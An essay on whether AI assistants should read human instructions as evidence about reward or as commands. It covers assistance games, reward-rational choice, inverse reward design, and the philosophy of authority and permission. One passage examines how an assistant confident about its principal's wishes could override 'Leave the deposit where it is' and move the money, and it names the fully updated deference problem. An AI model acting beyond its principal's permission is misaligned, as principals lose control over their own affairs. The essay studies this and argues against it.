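# Interpreting human instructions as evidence about reward rather than as commands

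## Why an instruction can be read as evidence

An AI assistant can treat an instruction as an order to carry out or as evidence of what the speaker wants. Usually both readings lead to the same action, as when someone asks for tomorrow's weather. The choice matters when people misspeak, act on a false belief, or ask for something large in few words. Over the past decade, researchers in robotics and machine learning have built formal models of the second reading, in which the assistant combines the instruction with whatever else it knows to work out what would serve the speaker.

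Suppose a person tells an assistant, "From now on, you decide about my savings," and part of the money is in a fixed-term deposit that matures on Friday. The assistant could take over completely, choosing the investments this week and in ten years' time without asking again. It could decide about the maturing deposit and leave the rest alone, guessing that this one choice had been wearing the person down. Or it could list a few options for the deposit, with the costs of each, and let the person choose. A complete takeover fits the words best, but it is much less clear that it suits the *principal*, the person whose instructions the assistant acts on.

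### Orders given by mistake

*Blind obedience* means carrying out every order as given, without trying to infer what the principal wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show its appeal and its weakness with a self-driving car. The car should give way if its owner tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches on manual driving by accident. A blindly obedient car gives way in both cases because it has received the same order.

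Under the *evidential reading*, the assistant uses the order to revise its belief about what the principal wants before it acts. It compares how likely the order would be if the principal wanted manual control with how likely it would be if they did not, then picks the action that looks best under the revised belief. People rarely seize the wheel on an icy road unless they want to steer, so seizing it is strong evidence that the principal wants manual control. A child knocking a switch is almost no evidence, because that can happen whether or not anybody wants to drive.

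Requests that rest on a mistaken belief are harder to interpret than slips of the hand. *BASIS* (2026), a test of how well AI models help users who have misread their own situation, covers such requests. In one example, the user sees only an error message about a missing software module, forms a belief about the cause, and makes a request based on it. Carrying out the request faithfully doesn't fix the error. The person with the savings could be in a similar position if they made the request because they think the assistant can predict interest rates.

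### A belief about reward, in numbers

The models represent what the principal wants as a *reward function*, a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes or courses of action the principal wants more. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define it for a robot as a map from trajectories (complete courses of action) to numbers. The assistant cannot look this function up, and the principal probably could not write it down. So the assistant starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward function before it hears the instruction, and updates it to a *posterior*, the probabilities afterwards. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a principal with that reward function would have said these words.

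That chance has to come from some model of how people choose what to say. The usual model makes them *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often, but not always, and the probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward. A *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliable they are. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they settle on the best option every time. (Milli and colleagues divide by β where most others multiply, so in their paper a high value means a more erratic human.)

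This version of the savings case uses invented numbers and leaves out the wish for advice to keep the arithmetic short, so there are two candidate reward functions. A principal who wants a full transfer scores a complete takeover at 1 and a decision about the deposit alone at 0. A principal who wants help only with the deposit scores the takeover at 0 and the single decision at 1. Either could say "From now on, you decide about my savings", which calls for the takeover, or "You decide about this deposit", which calls for the single decision. The assistant's prior probability that the principal wants a full transfer is 20%.

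With β = 1, a principal who wants the full transfer picks the broad sentence with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%. A principal who wants help only with the deposit picks it 27% of the time, through haste or loose wording. After hearing the broad sentence, the assistant computes

$$P(\text{full transfer}\mid\text{broad sentence})=\frac{0.2\times 0.73}{0.2\times 0.73+0.8\times 0.27}\approx 0.40.$$

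The instruction doubles the probability that the person wants a full transfer, but this is still the less likely wish. An assistant that maximises expected reward therefore decides only about the deposit, which has an expected score of 0.6, against 0.4 for taking over the savings. With β = 3, the posterior is 83% and the same assistant takes over the savings. With β = 0, the words carry no information and the belief stays at 20%. The sentence and the prior are identical in all three calculations, so the results differ only because of how carefully the assistant assumes people choose their words.

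The scoring is too simple because it gives an unwanted takeover and an unwanted act of restraint the same score of 0, although with somebody's savings the takeover would probably do far more damage. The model of the speaker is also simplified, and Milli and colleagues concede that humans are not truly noisily rational.

### The assistance game

Bayes' rule determines what the assistant should believe, but not how it should act on that belief. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, leaves the same gap. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that watches a person in the morning and learns that the person wants coffee. The robot should then help the person get coffee rather than come to want it itself. A less obvious problem is that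 the technique assumes the person is simply doing the task efficiently. Making coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot teaches it less than explaining the steps and pointing out where the spare supplies are.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a game of the same name, which later work mostly calls an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world. A parameter θ fixes the reward function, and both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human observes its value. At each step, both players observe the state of the world and act, then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to find out θ and the human has a reason to reveal it, without any separate rule about teaching or learning.

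An instruction becomes a signal in this game because of who knows what. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has a compact version in which the human's policy maps private preferences to actions, and the assistant's policy maps the human's observed action to an action of its own. The preferences enter the human's map and are absent from the assistant's. Within a round, then, the assistant can suit this particular human only through what the human's action gives away. (Over many rounds it also learns from the rewards it receives.)

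For longer games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. If two different histories of orders leave the robot with the same belief in the same situation, those policies prescribe the same behaviour. Under these policies, an order matters only for what it reveals, and authority is not a separate consideration.

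A small example from the same paper shows how the human can exploit this. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, so it does best to act as if θ were the average, 1/6. It makes 90 staples, because they are worth 75 on that estimate and 50 of each would be worth only 50.

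A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, this human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, instead of the mixed batch, worth 50. So the human makes one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the optimal solution, the human does this for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, although for a human working alone it is the best choice only at exactly 0.5.

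People who know how an assistant interprets instructions will choose their words partly for their effect on the assistant. Someone tired of an assistant's constant requests for permission might say "From now on, you decide" mainly to make the questions stop. An assistant that treated the sentence as a plain report of preference would misinterpret it.

### From "Do What I Mean" to reward learning

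The aim of having a computer act on what a person meant is older than the mathematics for doing so. Warren Teitelman, in *History of Interlisp* (2008), recalls working one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters, producing names the computer did not recognise. Any competent programmer would have understood what he meant, so he wrote DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for the programming system that became Interlisp. When the system hit an unknown name, DWIM compared it with a list of names that suited the context. If the closest match was close enough, as with a doubled letter, DWIM made the correction without asking. Otherwise it offered that match and asked for approval. Teitelman dates the program to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968.

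DWIM guessed what the user meant and roughly measured its confidence in the guess, but it did not score how much the user wanted each result. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter calls wrong corrections harmless, since the user would have had to step in anyway, unless a correction set off something destructive, which it says had not happened yet. The *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, describes such a case from programmers' folklore. It says Teitelman added a similar feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where a colleague typed a command to delete old backup files. There were none, so the program interpreted the command as one to delete everything, and began doing so. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

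Milli and colleagues cite DWIM as an early system of the kind they study. Reward learning, the field that infers reward functions from human behaviour, supplied the score that DWIM lacked and found evidence in much more than typed input. Jeon and colleagues count demonstrations and comparisons as evidence, along with a shove that moves the robot aside or a row of shoes that somebody has lined up by the door. When a person switches a robot off in a panic, a blindly obedient robot stops, while a robot that treats being switched off as evidence also infers that its next action had a very low reward and avoids it in future.

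Earlier assistance games were small, with around ten possible reward functions or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too high and the player breaks a single block. Read as a command, that action covers only one block, but the assistant works out the right height from it and removes the other surplus blocks. The assistant reduced a simulated player's building actions from about 200 to 158 per house and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help.

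*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language assistants. A language model proposes several things the user might have meant and rates how well each fits the conversation, as a substitute for exact probabilities. The assistant asks a question only if it estimates that asking first, after subtracting the user's effort to answer, is worth more than acting now. In a household-planning test with simulated users, this method satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often brought no benefit. By the same logic, an assistant could reasonably move the matured deposit without asking into an account that the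 principal can empty tomorrow, but should ask before locking it up for five years.

### What the principal wants and what the assistant may do

In an assistance game, the assistant takes the action with the highest expected reward, so its belief about what the principal wants settles what it should do. Outside the game, what the principal wants and what the assistant should do are separate questions, and DWIM's designers already treated them that way. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM made most corrections by itself. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it announced the correction and gave the user a chance to refuse. The user's choice of mode changed what DWIM could do with its guess about a misspelled name, but not the guess itself.

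Suppose there was no accident, and the child in the car sincerely wants to drive and makes this plain. The evidence about the child's wishes is now as good as it could be, but the car still shouldn't hand over the wheel. An assistant could likewise be 95% sure that the principal would be happier with the savings in an index fund and still not know whether it may move the money. Milli and colleagues urge similar caution for a different reason. They think a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly contain errors, so they want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, even though a robot with a perfect model would do better to use its own judgement.

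"From now on, you decide about my savings" is an awkward case because it is evidence about what the principal wants done with the money, and its wording also gives the assistant permission to do it.

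## What a command does that evidence does not

If an instruction is only evidence, then telling an assistant to do something only informs it. Philosophers of law have long doubted that orders and requests only convey information.

The philosopher David Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, separates three ways of giving someone a reason to act. A friend who points out that making a scene at work would sour relations in the department *reveals* a reason that already existed. A grocer who raises the price of milk *triggers* one, because her customers already had a general reason to save money and the new price turns it into a reason to buy less milk. Asking a colleague to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest them looks different, because the request gives them a reason to read it that they didn't have before. Enoch calls this *robust* reason-giving.

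The evidential reading treats every instruction like the friend's remark. Enoch suggests that robust reason-giving may be a special kind of triggering, in which the colleague already had a reason to read the draft if anyone asked, and the request triggered it. But that still requires a standing reason to do what people ask. In an assistance game, the assistant's only standing reason is to increase the principal's reward, so an order can matter only as evidence about what would increase it.

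### Reasons that replace deliberation

In *Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons* (1982), Hart identifies two features of the reason a commander intends to give. It is *content-independent*, meaning that the order is supposed to count as a reason whatever action is ordered. An account holder can order a transfer on Monday and forbid the same transfer on Tuesday, and the holder's instruction is the reason both times. It is also *peremptory*, meaning that the hearer is supposed to follow the commander's will instead of deliberating about whether to act.

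Commands differ from evidence more in being peremptory than in being content-independent. A command is meant to cut off the assistant's own deliberation, while evidence is weighed with everything else the assistant knows. Evidence can be content-independent too, since a reliable witness gives us reason to believe whatever they report, and a principal's words are some evidence of a wish, whatever the wish is.

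The philosopher Joseph Raz had already made a similar point with *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (Moreso, 2024) describes a legal norm as giving people a reason to do what it prescribes and a further reason not to act on considerations against doing so. Suppose the principal says, "Keep the deposit in cash", and the assistant knows that inflation will reduce its value. If the instruction is evidence, inflation still counts against cash. If it is a command in Raz's sense, the assistant may think about inflation and mention it, but should not move the money because of it.

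Raz's theory does not quite demand blind obedience, because it covers only legitimate authority. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* goes further, arguing that weightier reasons can defeat even a legitimate directive, and that these can include reasons the directive excludes.

Raz uses the *normal justification thesis* to explain why a sensible agent would set relevant reasons aside. In Darwall's version (2011, *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*), A normally has authority over B if B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by treating A's directives as authoritative. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, lists a companion claim, that directives should rest on reasons that apply to the people they address. An order is then a kind of summary of those reasons, so anyone who obeys it and also weighs the reasons counts them twice.

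An evidential assistant can imitate part of this. If it believes the principal thought about inflation before choosing cash, then inflation gives it no reason to doubt the choice. The philosopher Daniel Star gives a related account of exclusionary reasons, based on the view that reasons are a kind of evidence. But if the assistant learns that the principal forgot about inflation, it will take inflation into account again. For Raz, by contrast, an order can bind even when it rests on a mistake, because checking every order for mistakes would lose the benefit of having an authority.

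The normal justification thesis has an awkward consequence in the savings case. A principal usually knows their own wishes better than the assistant does, which supports the principal's authority over the assistant. But if the assistant knows more about investing, the principal might get better results by treating its directions as binding. The thesis then seems to give the assistant authority over the principal, even though nobody asked it to take charge. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) examines Stephen Darwall's counterexample of a financial expert. I might do much better by following the expert's directions, but the expert would still have no authority over me. Raz later excluded some such cases by adding the condition that authority extends only to matters where getting the decision right is more important than making it oneself. People will disagree about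 whether their savings are such a matter. They may also struggle to tell whether the expert is any good. This is a problem because, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz's view requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it.

I think Darwall is right about the savings example. Evidence that someone would be better off if the assistant decided is a good reason to offer help, but it doesn't give the assistant the authority to decide.

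### When the assistant already knows the wish

A barometer is useful to someone indoors who wants to know whether it is raining. Once they are standing in the rain, it tells them nothing more about that. The rain *screens off* the barometer: given the fact itself, the sign of the fact adds no information. Instructions behave the same way under the evidential reading. Write *u* for the principal's words, *a* for an action and θ for whatever fixes the reward function. Then

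$$\mathbb E[R(a;\theta)\mid \theta,u]=R(a;\theta).$$

An assistant that knows θ can cross out *u*. The principal's words have no further bearing on which action is best.

The effect is gradual when the assistant is confident but not certain. In the savings example with β = 1, "From now on, you decide about my savings" multiplies the odds that the person wants a full transfer by *e*, about 2.7, which raised the probability from 20% to 40%. If the assistant instead started from 1%, because it had years of messages in which the person described picking investments as a favourite hobby, the same sentence would raise the probability only to 2.7%, which would not change what the assistant does.

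Now let the person say "Leave the deposit where it is" to an assistant that is already 99% sure they would be happier with the money in an index fund. Under the same assumptions about how people choose their words, the sentence lowers that figure to about 97%, and an assistant that maximises expected reward moves the money. Taken as a command, the sentence weighs exactly as much as it would have if the assistant knew nothing about the person's tastes. (Safety researchers call a version of this worry the problem of *fully updated deference*: an assistant that has learnt all it can about the principal's wishes has no remaining reason to defer.)

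In *What Makes Requests Normative?*, Weltman (2022) defends the view that a request for the salt matters only because it reveals that somebody wants the salt, while conceding that almost nobody likes this view. One objection is that some requests seem to convey no new information but still give a reason to act. If two people both know that the cat's litter box is dirty, whose turn it is to clean it, and that the job is a day late, asking still seems to add a reason to do it. Weltman replies that the request does convey new information, for instance that the speaker is annoyed enough to bring it up. On this account, a mind-reader who already knew that would gain no new reason from the request.

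Weltman imagines a party host who announces that, for tonight, requests and wishes will express exactly the same strength of desire. The host then *requests* the carrot on a guest's left and *wishes* for the one on the right. The guest is right-handed and has time to pass only one. If a request gave the guest a reason to act beyond the desire it expresses, the guest should pass the left carrot. Weltman thinks the guest should pass whichever carrot is easier to pass, and admits to having no argument for this beyond finding it compelling.

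*The Paper Chase Case and Epistemic Accounts of Request Normativity* (Weltman 2024) gives a better case. Someone knows that a neighbour is about to ask them to look after the neighbour's cats, an easy favour the two have often done for each other. They quickly arrange to be away so that the neighbour won't ask. If only the request creates a reason to help, they have avoided having that reason, yet their behaviour looks about as bad as a flat refusal.

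I find the cat example persuasive for favours, but it doesn't settle cases where the speaker has the right to decide. Suppose the neighbour says "Please don't go into my flat while I'm away", and the other person knows the neighbour would be glad to come home to fed cats. Knowing that doesn't give them permission to go in. The neighbour's words matter because it is the neighbour's flat, and the same goes for the principal's savings.

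### What an imperative expresses

The imperative form of a sentence such as "Close the window" does not seem to settle whether it expresses an order or a wish, because imperatives have many uses. Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, point to "Get well soon!", which the hearer cannot simply carry out, and "Have a cookie", which is an offer. A stranger who says "Take the train that leaves from over there" may not care whether anyone takes it.

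In the linguist Paul Portner's theory, each person in a conversation has a *to-do list*. An assertion adds to the information everyone shares, and an imperative adds an item to the hearer's list. The other participants then judge the hearer's actions partly by how well they serve those items. "You decide about my savings" would put deciding about the savings on the assistant's list, and Portner can explain this without referring to what the speaker wants. His theory best fits the view that instructions are commands. Condoravdi and Lauer object that it makes too many imperatives binding, since a guest who hears "Have a drink!" would be committed to drinking.

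*Imperatives*, a survey by Magdalena Kaufmann (2019), summarises her own account, in which an imperative contains a silent relative of "should". "Close the window" means roughly that the hearer should close it, given somebody's wishes or goals, or a set of rules, depending on the context. Extra conditions stop people from using an imperative merely to describe. One is that the speaker must count as knowing perfectly what those wishes or rules require. So when the wishes are the speaker's own, an imperative carries information about them. But reading instructions as evidence is useful largely because speakers make mistakes, and this condition treats them as if they didn't.

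Condoravdi and Lauer's own proposal is the closest fit. An imperative publicly commits the speaker to an *effective preference*, one that has survived the speaker's weighing of conflicting desires and will guide what they do. Whether the hearer must comply depends on facts outside language, such as who has authority over whom. The theory explains why someone can sensibly answer "No, you don't, you're lying" to "I want you to give me an aspirin" but not to "Give me an aspirin!" Uttering the imperative creates the commitment, so there is nothing to lie about.

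An assistant trying to infer the reward function still has to infer the speaker's private wish from this public commitment, and the two can differ. Condoravdi and Lauer discuss the grudging "OK, go to Paris then since you want it so much!", where the speaker gives way but still wishes otherwise. Similarly, if an assistant has recommended the same fund six times and the principal finally says "Fine, buy it", the assistant has the principal's commitment but rather little evidence that the principal wants the fund.

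Linguists have not settled on one theory. Starr's *A preference semantics for imperatives* (2020) also builds on preferences, while Lasersohn's *Coordination of unmatched clause types and dynamic look-ahead* keeps the to-do lists. None of these theories makes the evidential reading part of the grammar. Even on Condoravdi and Lauer's account, an imperative can do more than express a preference. When the speaker has power over the hearer, the speaker's public preferences set limits on what the hearer may do, and a new imperative can widen those limits.

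### Permission

Some words change what other people are allowed to do. A surgeon who knows that a patient wants an operation still needs the patient's consent. Weltman describes a diner who wants to eat healthily and plans to ask a friend to step in if they order something unhealthy. The friend knows this, and when the diner orders a bucket of french fries before making the request, the friend cancels the order. The friend was right about what the diner wanted, but wasn't entitled to cancel the order without being asked.

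This seems to count against the view that requests are only evidence. Weltman answers that what is missing is consent, which people can give without requesting anything. A tree's owner can say "Pick lemons from my tree if you need them" without wanting anybody to pick lemons. If a neighbour later hears that the owner would like the tree picked, the neighbour can go ahead without checking. Weltman suggests imagining the consent and the request at different times to see which one matters in a given case.

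In the savings example, the person can give permission and evidence of what they want separately. Suppose that on Monday they sign a form that lets the assistant trade in the account, but say nothing about wanting it to. On Wednesday the assistant infers from their messages that they are sick of thinking about the deposit. It may now act. Without the form, the same inference would entitle it only to prepare some options and ask, and it would have to leave the money where it was.

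"From now on, you decide about my savings" does both jobs at once, so I think a *hand-over request*, an instruction that asks the assistant to make decisions the principal would otherwise make, is normally both evidence and authorization. One way to write this down is to let the words enter the assistant's decision twice:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A(u)}\ \mathbb E[R(a;\theta)\mid u].$$

Here *A(u)* is the set of actions the principal has permitted, given the words *u*. The expectation treats those words as evidence about reward. In an assistance game, the words affect only the expectation, because the set of available actions doesn't depend on what the principal has permitted.

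The difference matters when the principal's words grant less than the assistant infers they want. In the savings model with β = 1, suppose the assistant starts out 98% sure that the person would like a full transfer. If the person says only "You decide about this deposit," the probability falls to about 95%, and an assistant that goes by expected reward alone still takes over all the person's savings, even though they offered it only one decision. Restricting the assistant to *A(u)* rules out a full takeover, however confident the assistant is.

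In the opposite case, the permission is broad and the wish is probably narrow. Given the broad sentence and a starting probability of 20%, the assistant decides only about the deposit. It may do so, because permission to do something doesn't oblige it to. It could still fail the person by neglecting a job they were counting on it to do. But evidence about wishes can justify an assistant in doing less than its permission covers, though it can't by itself entitle the assistant to do more.

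Permission also differs from evidence because the principal can withdraw it by saying so. An assistant that acts only on an inferred wish has no permission for the principal to withdraw, so it treats "Stop managing my money" as one more observation to weigh against all the evidence that the principal wanted its help.

A defender of the purely evidential reading could answer that the separate set *A(u)* is unnecessary. Most people hate it when others move their money without asking, so the reward function can include a large penalty for doing that, and the assistant will learn to wait for permission. This would give the right behaviour for many principals, but the protection then depends on the assistant's estimate of how much this particular person minds. A person who seems easygoing gets less protection, and the friend at the restaurant would do nothing wrong by interfering after learning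 that the diner secretly hoped for it. Weltman notes that a strict utilitarian could accept that result and treat consent as just another sign of what makes people better off. I find it hard to accept for somebody's savings, partly because the assistant would be making an estimate that affects its own power.

The assistant still has to infer what the principal permitted. If consent happens in a person's mind, as some philosophers hold, even an explicit "yes" is only very good evidence of it. A principal who says "my savings" may or may not mean to include a pension. And someone who made the request because they thought the assistant could predict interest rates has agreed to something other than what they are getting. But inferring what someone agreed to is different from inferring what they would like, and the assistant can be confident about the second without knowing the first.

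### Preferences or the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the more basic idea that an assistant should aim at its principal's preferences. They call the dominant approach *preferentist*. It assumes, among other things, that an AI system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Inferring a reward function from instructions usually serves that aim.

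They also argue that there may be no reward function to find. People hold values that they cannot trade off on a single scale, and they construct many of their preferences from reasons as the need arises, so those preferences shift with time and context. The person with the savings may never have ranked a secure old age against helping a daughter buy a flat now. They might even be handing over the decision to avoid making that comparison. An assistant that calculates a posterior over reward functions would then be estimating something that doesn't exist yet, and its confident answer would settle the question for the person.

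Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role help agree on its norms. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, while a general assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. Permission fits naturally into this proposal, because we expect anyone who handles other people's money to stay within what the client has authorized, whatever they have inferred about the client.

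I think the best reply is that following such norms still requires learning preferences. A good assistant finds out what this particular person wants, and it needs a way to do so from loose and mistaken instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves still consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing between two accounts by interest rate and ease of withdrawal is plausibly such a task. There is also a practical difficulty, since people have to negotiate the norms before an assistant can follow them, and they may not agree.

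Treating the norms as part of the principal's preferences doesn't answer the objection. Most principals would rather have an assistant that respects the norms, but some would not. Even strong evidence that a person would be delighted for the assistant to empty their husband's account doesn't make it acceptable to do so. Satisfying preferences therefore can't be the assistant's whole job, but the evidential reading can still guide the smaller task of working out which of the permitted actions would serve the principal best. Human financial advisers commonly work under similar rules. They have to find out about a client's aims and circumstances, and they still need the client's authority to trade.

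## The reward-rational choice model of instructions

To work out which permitted action would serve the principal best, the assistant needs to know how likely someone with a given wish is to say these words. The savings calculation derived that probability by assuming that the person could have said only one of two sentences and that each sentence called for one definite course of action. Jeon and colleagues make both assumptions explicit in a model they call *reward-rational implicit choice*. The choice is often implicit because someone who pushes a robot aside, for example, may not think of that as a choice.

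### Choice set, grounding and the exponential rule

The *choice set* C contains everything the principal could have said or done. It is explicit when the assistant shows someone two plans and asks which is better, and implicit when the person just speaks. The *grounding* ψ maps each option to the behaviour it calls for from the assistant. The grounding is necessary because reward functions score courses of action, not sentences. For example, "Avoid the rug" has to be mapped to a path around the rug before it can be assigned a reward. When a sentence leaves several courses of action open, the grounding maps it to a probability distribution over them, and the sentence's reward is their average reward under that distribution.

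Write c* for the option the principal chose, r for a candidate reward function and ξ for a course of action. The probability of the choice is then

$$P(c^*\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

The sum in the denominator covers the things the principal didn't say. If another sentence would have served a principal with reward function r much better, then c* was an unlikely choice for that principal. The assistant works this out for every candidate and applies Bayes' rule:

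$$P(r\mid c^*)=\frac{P(c^*\mid r,C)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(c^*\mid r',C)\,P(r')}.$$

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of finding the best one. Many probability distributions describe choices that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount. Of these, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that using it adds no other assumptions about how people choose. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

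*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the same formula from different premises, including that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values and that better options are more likely to be chosen. With three options, the odds of the first against the third equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. Adding differences in value must therefore multiply the odds, and only an exponential does that. Pitis offers these axioms as rules for designing agents, not as a description of people. Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way. Maximum entropy is a sensible default when we know only the size of people's errors, but we often also know something about their direction.

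As β grows without limit, the choice becomes a hard constraint. For groundings that map each option to a single course of action, it is

$$r(\psi(c^*))\ \ge\ r(\psi(c))\quad\text{for all } c\in C.$$

The assistant can then rule out every reward function under which another option would have been better. This simplifies the computation, but a single misspoken instruction can eliminate the true reward function. No later instruction can restore it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and this one is already zero.

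### A worked example: "Avoid the rug"

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. Here is a version with invented numbers. If the principal cares about the rug, going round it is worth 2 and going across it is worth 0. If not, going across is worth 1, because it is quicker, and going round is worth 0. The robot initially assigns each case a probability of one half. The principal can say "avoid the rug", which calls for going round, or "go straight", which calls for going across.

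With β = 1, a principal who cares about the rug says "avoid the rug" with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 88%. One who doesn't care says it with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. So

$$P(\text{rug matters}\mid\text{"avoid the rug"})=\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.27}\approx0.77.$$

With β = 3 the two probabilities are 99.8% and 4.7%, and the belief rises to 95%. In the hard-constraint limit it is 100%.

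Now suppose "avoid the rug" is the only thing the principal could have said. Both kinds of principal are then certain to say it, whatever the value of β, so the belief stays at 50%. The words mean the same thing as before, but they carry no information about what the principal wants because the principal had no alternative.

### Comparisons, the off switch and language

In a comparison, the choice set is the two courses of action shown, and each option is grounded to itself. Jeon and colleagues use reward functions that are weighted sums of features, such as keeping off the rug and reaching the goal. In the hard-constraint version, each answer then divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. An answer gives information only about features on which the two options differ. If both paths end at the goal and the principal chooses the one that avoids the rug, the robot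 learns nothing about how much the principal wants it to reach the goal.

A person watching a robot can press the off switch or leave it alone. Leaving it alone chooses the path the robot was about to take, while pressing it chooses the path so far followed by standing still for the remaining time. So switching a robot off is a comparison too. It shows that standing still was probably better than carrying on, but not what the robot should have done instead. Likewise, a principal who cancels a transfer into a fund gives the assistant evidence against that transfer, but much less evidence about any other fund.

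Studies have found that people give praise and blame relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground praise to what the robot did and blame to what the person expected it to do. A scolding after a decent performance then means that the person expected something better.

For language, the choice set is every instruction the principal might give in that setting. Jeon and colleagues ground each instruction to all the courses of action consistent with it, usually treating them as equally likely. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with both walking round a pond and standing still, but a principal who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so.

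More invented numbers show how the model captures this. One possible principal wants the robot to arrive dry, and assigns a reward of 2 to walking round and 0 to anything else. Another wants it to stay put, and assigns 2 to standing still and 0 to anything else. "Do not go into the water" allows both walking round and standing still, so its average reward is 1 for either principal. The other available sentences are "go straight", which leads through the water, and "stay where you are". With β = 1, the first principal says "Do not go into the water" 58% of the time. The second says it only 24% of the time, because "stay where you are" would serve them better. If the robot starts out thinking the two principals equally likely, hearing the sentence makes it 70% confident that it should walk round. Without "stay where you are" in the choice set, its confidence would remain at 50%. In this use,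 the model is equivalent to *rational speech acts*, a standard model of how listeners interpret words in context.

### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a reward function written by an engineer is evidence about the intended reward, though it seems to need no interpretation. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't give it a sensible value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava.

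Alice chose her function because it worked in the environments she had in mind. A function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, since they contained no lava, so her choice can't be evidence that she is indifferent to it. In the terms of Jeon and colleagues, the choice set is all the reward functions she could have written, and each is grounded to the behaviour it produces in the training environment. If r̃ is the written function, r the intended one and M̃ the training environment, then

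$$P(\tilde r\mid r,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde r,\tilde M)}[r(\xi)]\big),$$

where π describes how the robot behaves in M̃ when it follows r̃.

Applying Bayes' rule exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. One shortcut is to run r̃ in the training environment and treat the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot assumes she is a more reliable designer.

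The robot also has to plan differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it sample candidate reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Maximising expected reward would average over the candidates and ignore how much they disagree about lava. The worst case depends on where each function puts its zero, so the functions also need a common reference point. Using the robot's average behaviour in training as that point worked best.

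*Inverse Reward Design* tests this in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 5% lava. In two simple versions, the robot has a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In one, the designer's function has no meaningful weight for lava. In the other, the robot has two sensors that agree during training, but one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. In two harder versions, the robot gets 50-dimensional readings of each cell and has no lava indicator. The designer's intended rewards there are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

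The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simple versions, the robot that treated the written function as evidence reliably avoided lava, while the robot that took the function literally often drove into it. The results were similar when the designer's function used the raw readings. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label the terrain and then assigned rewards to its labels, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

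These results show that the inference can work, but not that it would work with real engineers. No human designers took part, and the model assumes that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. The method also relies on caution about anything unfamiliar, so the robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

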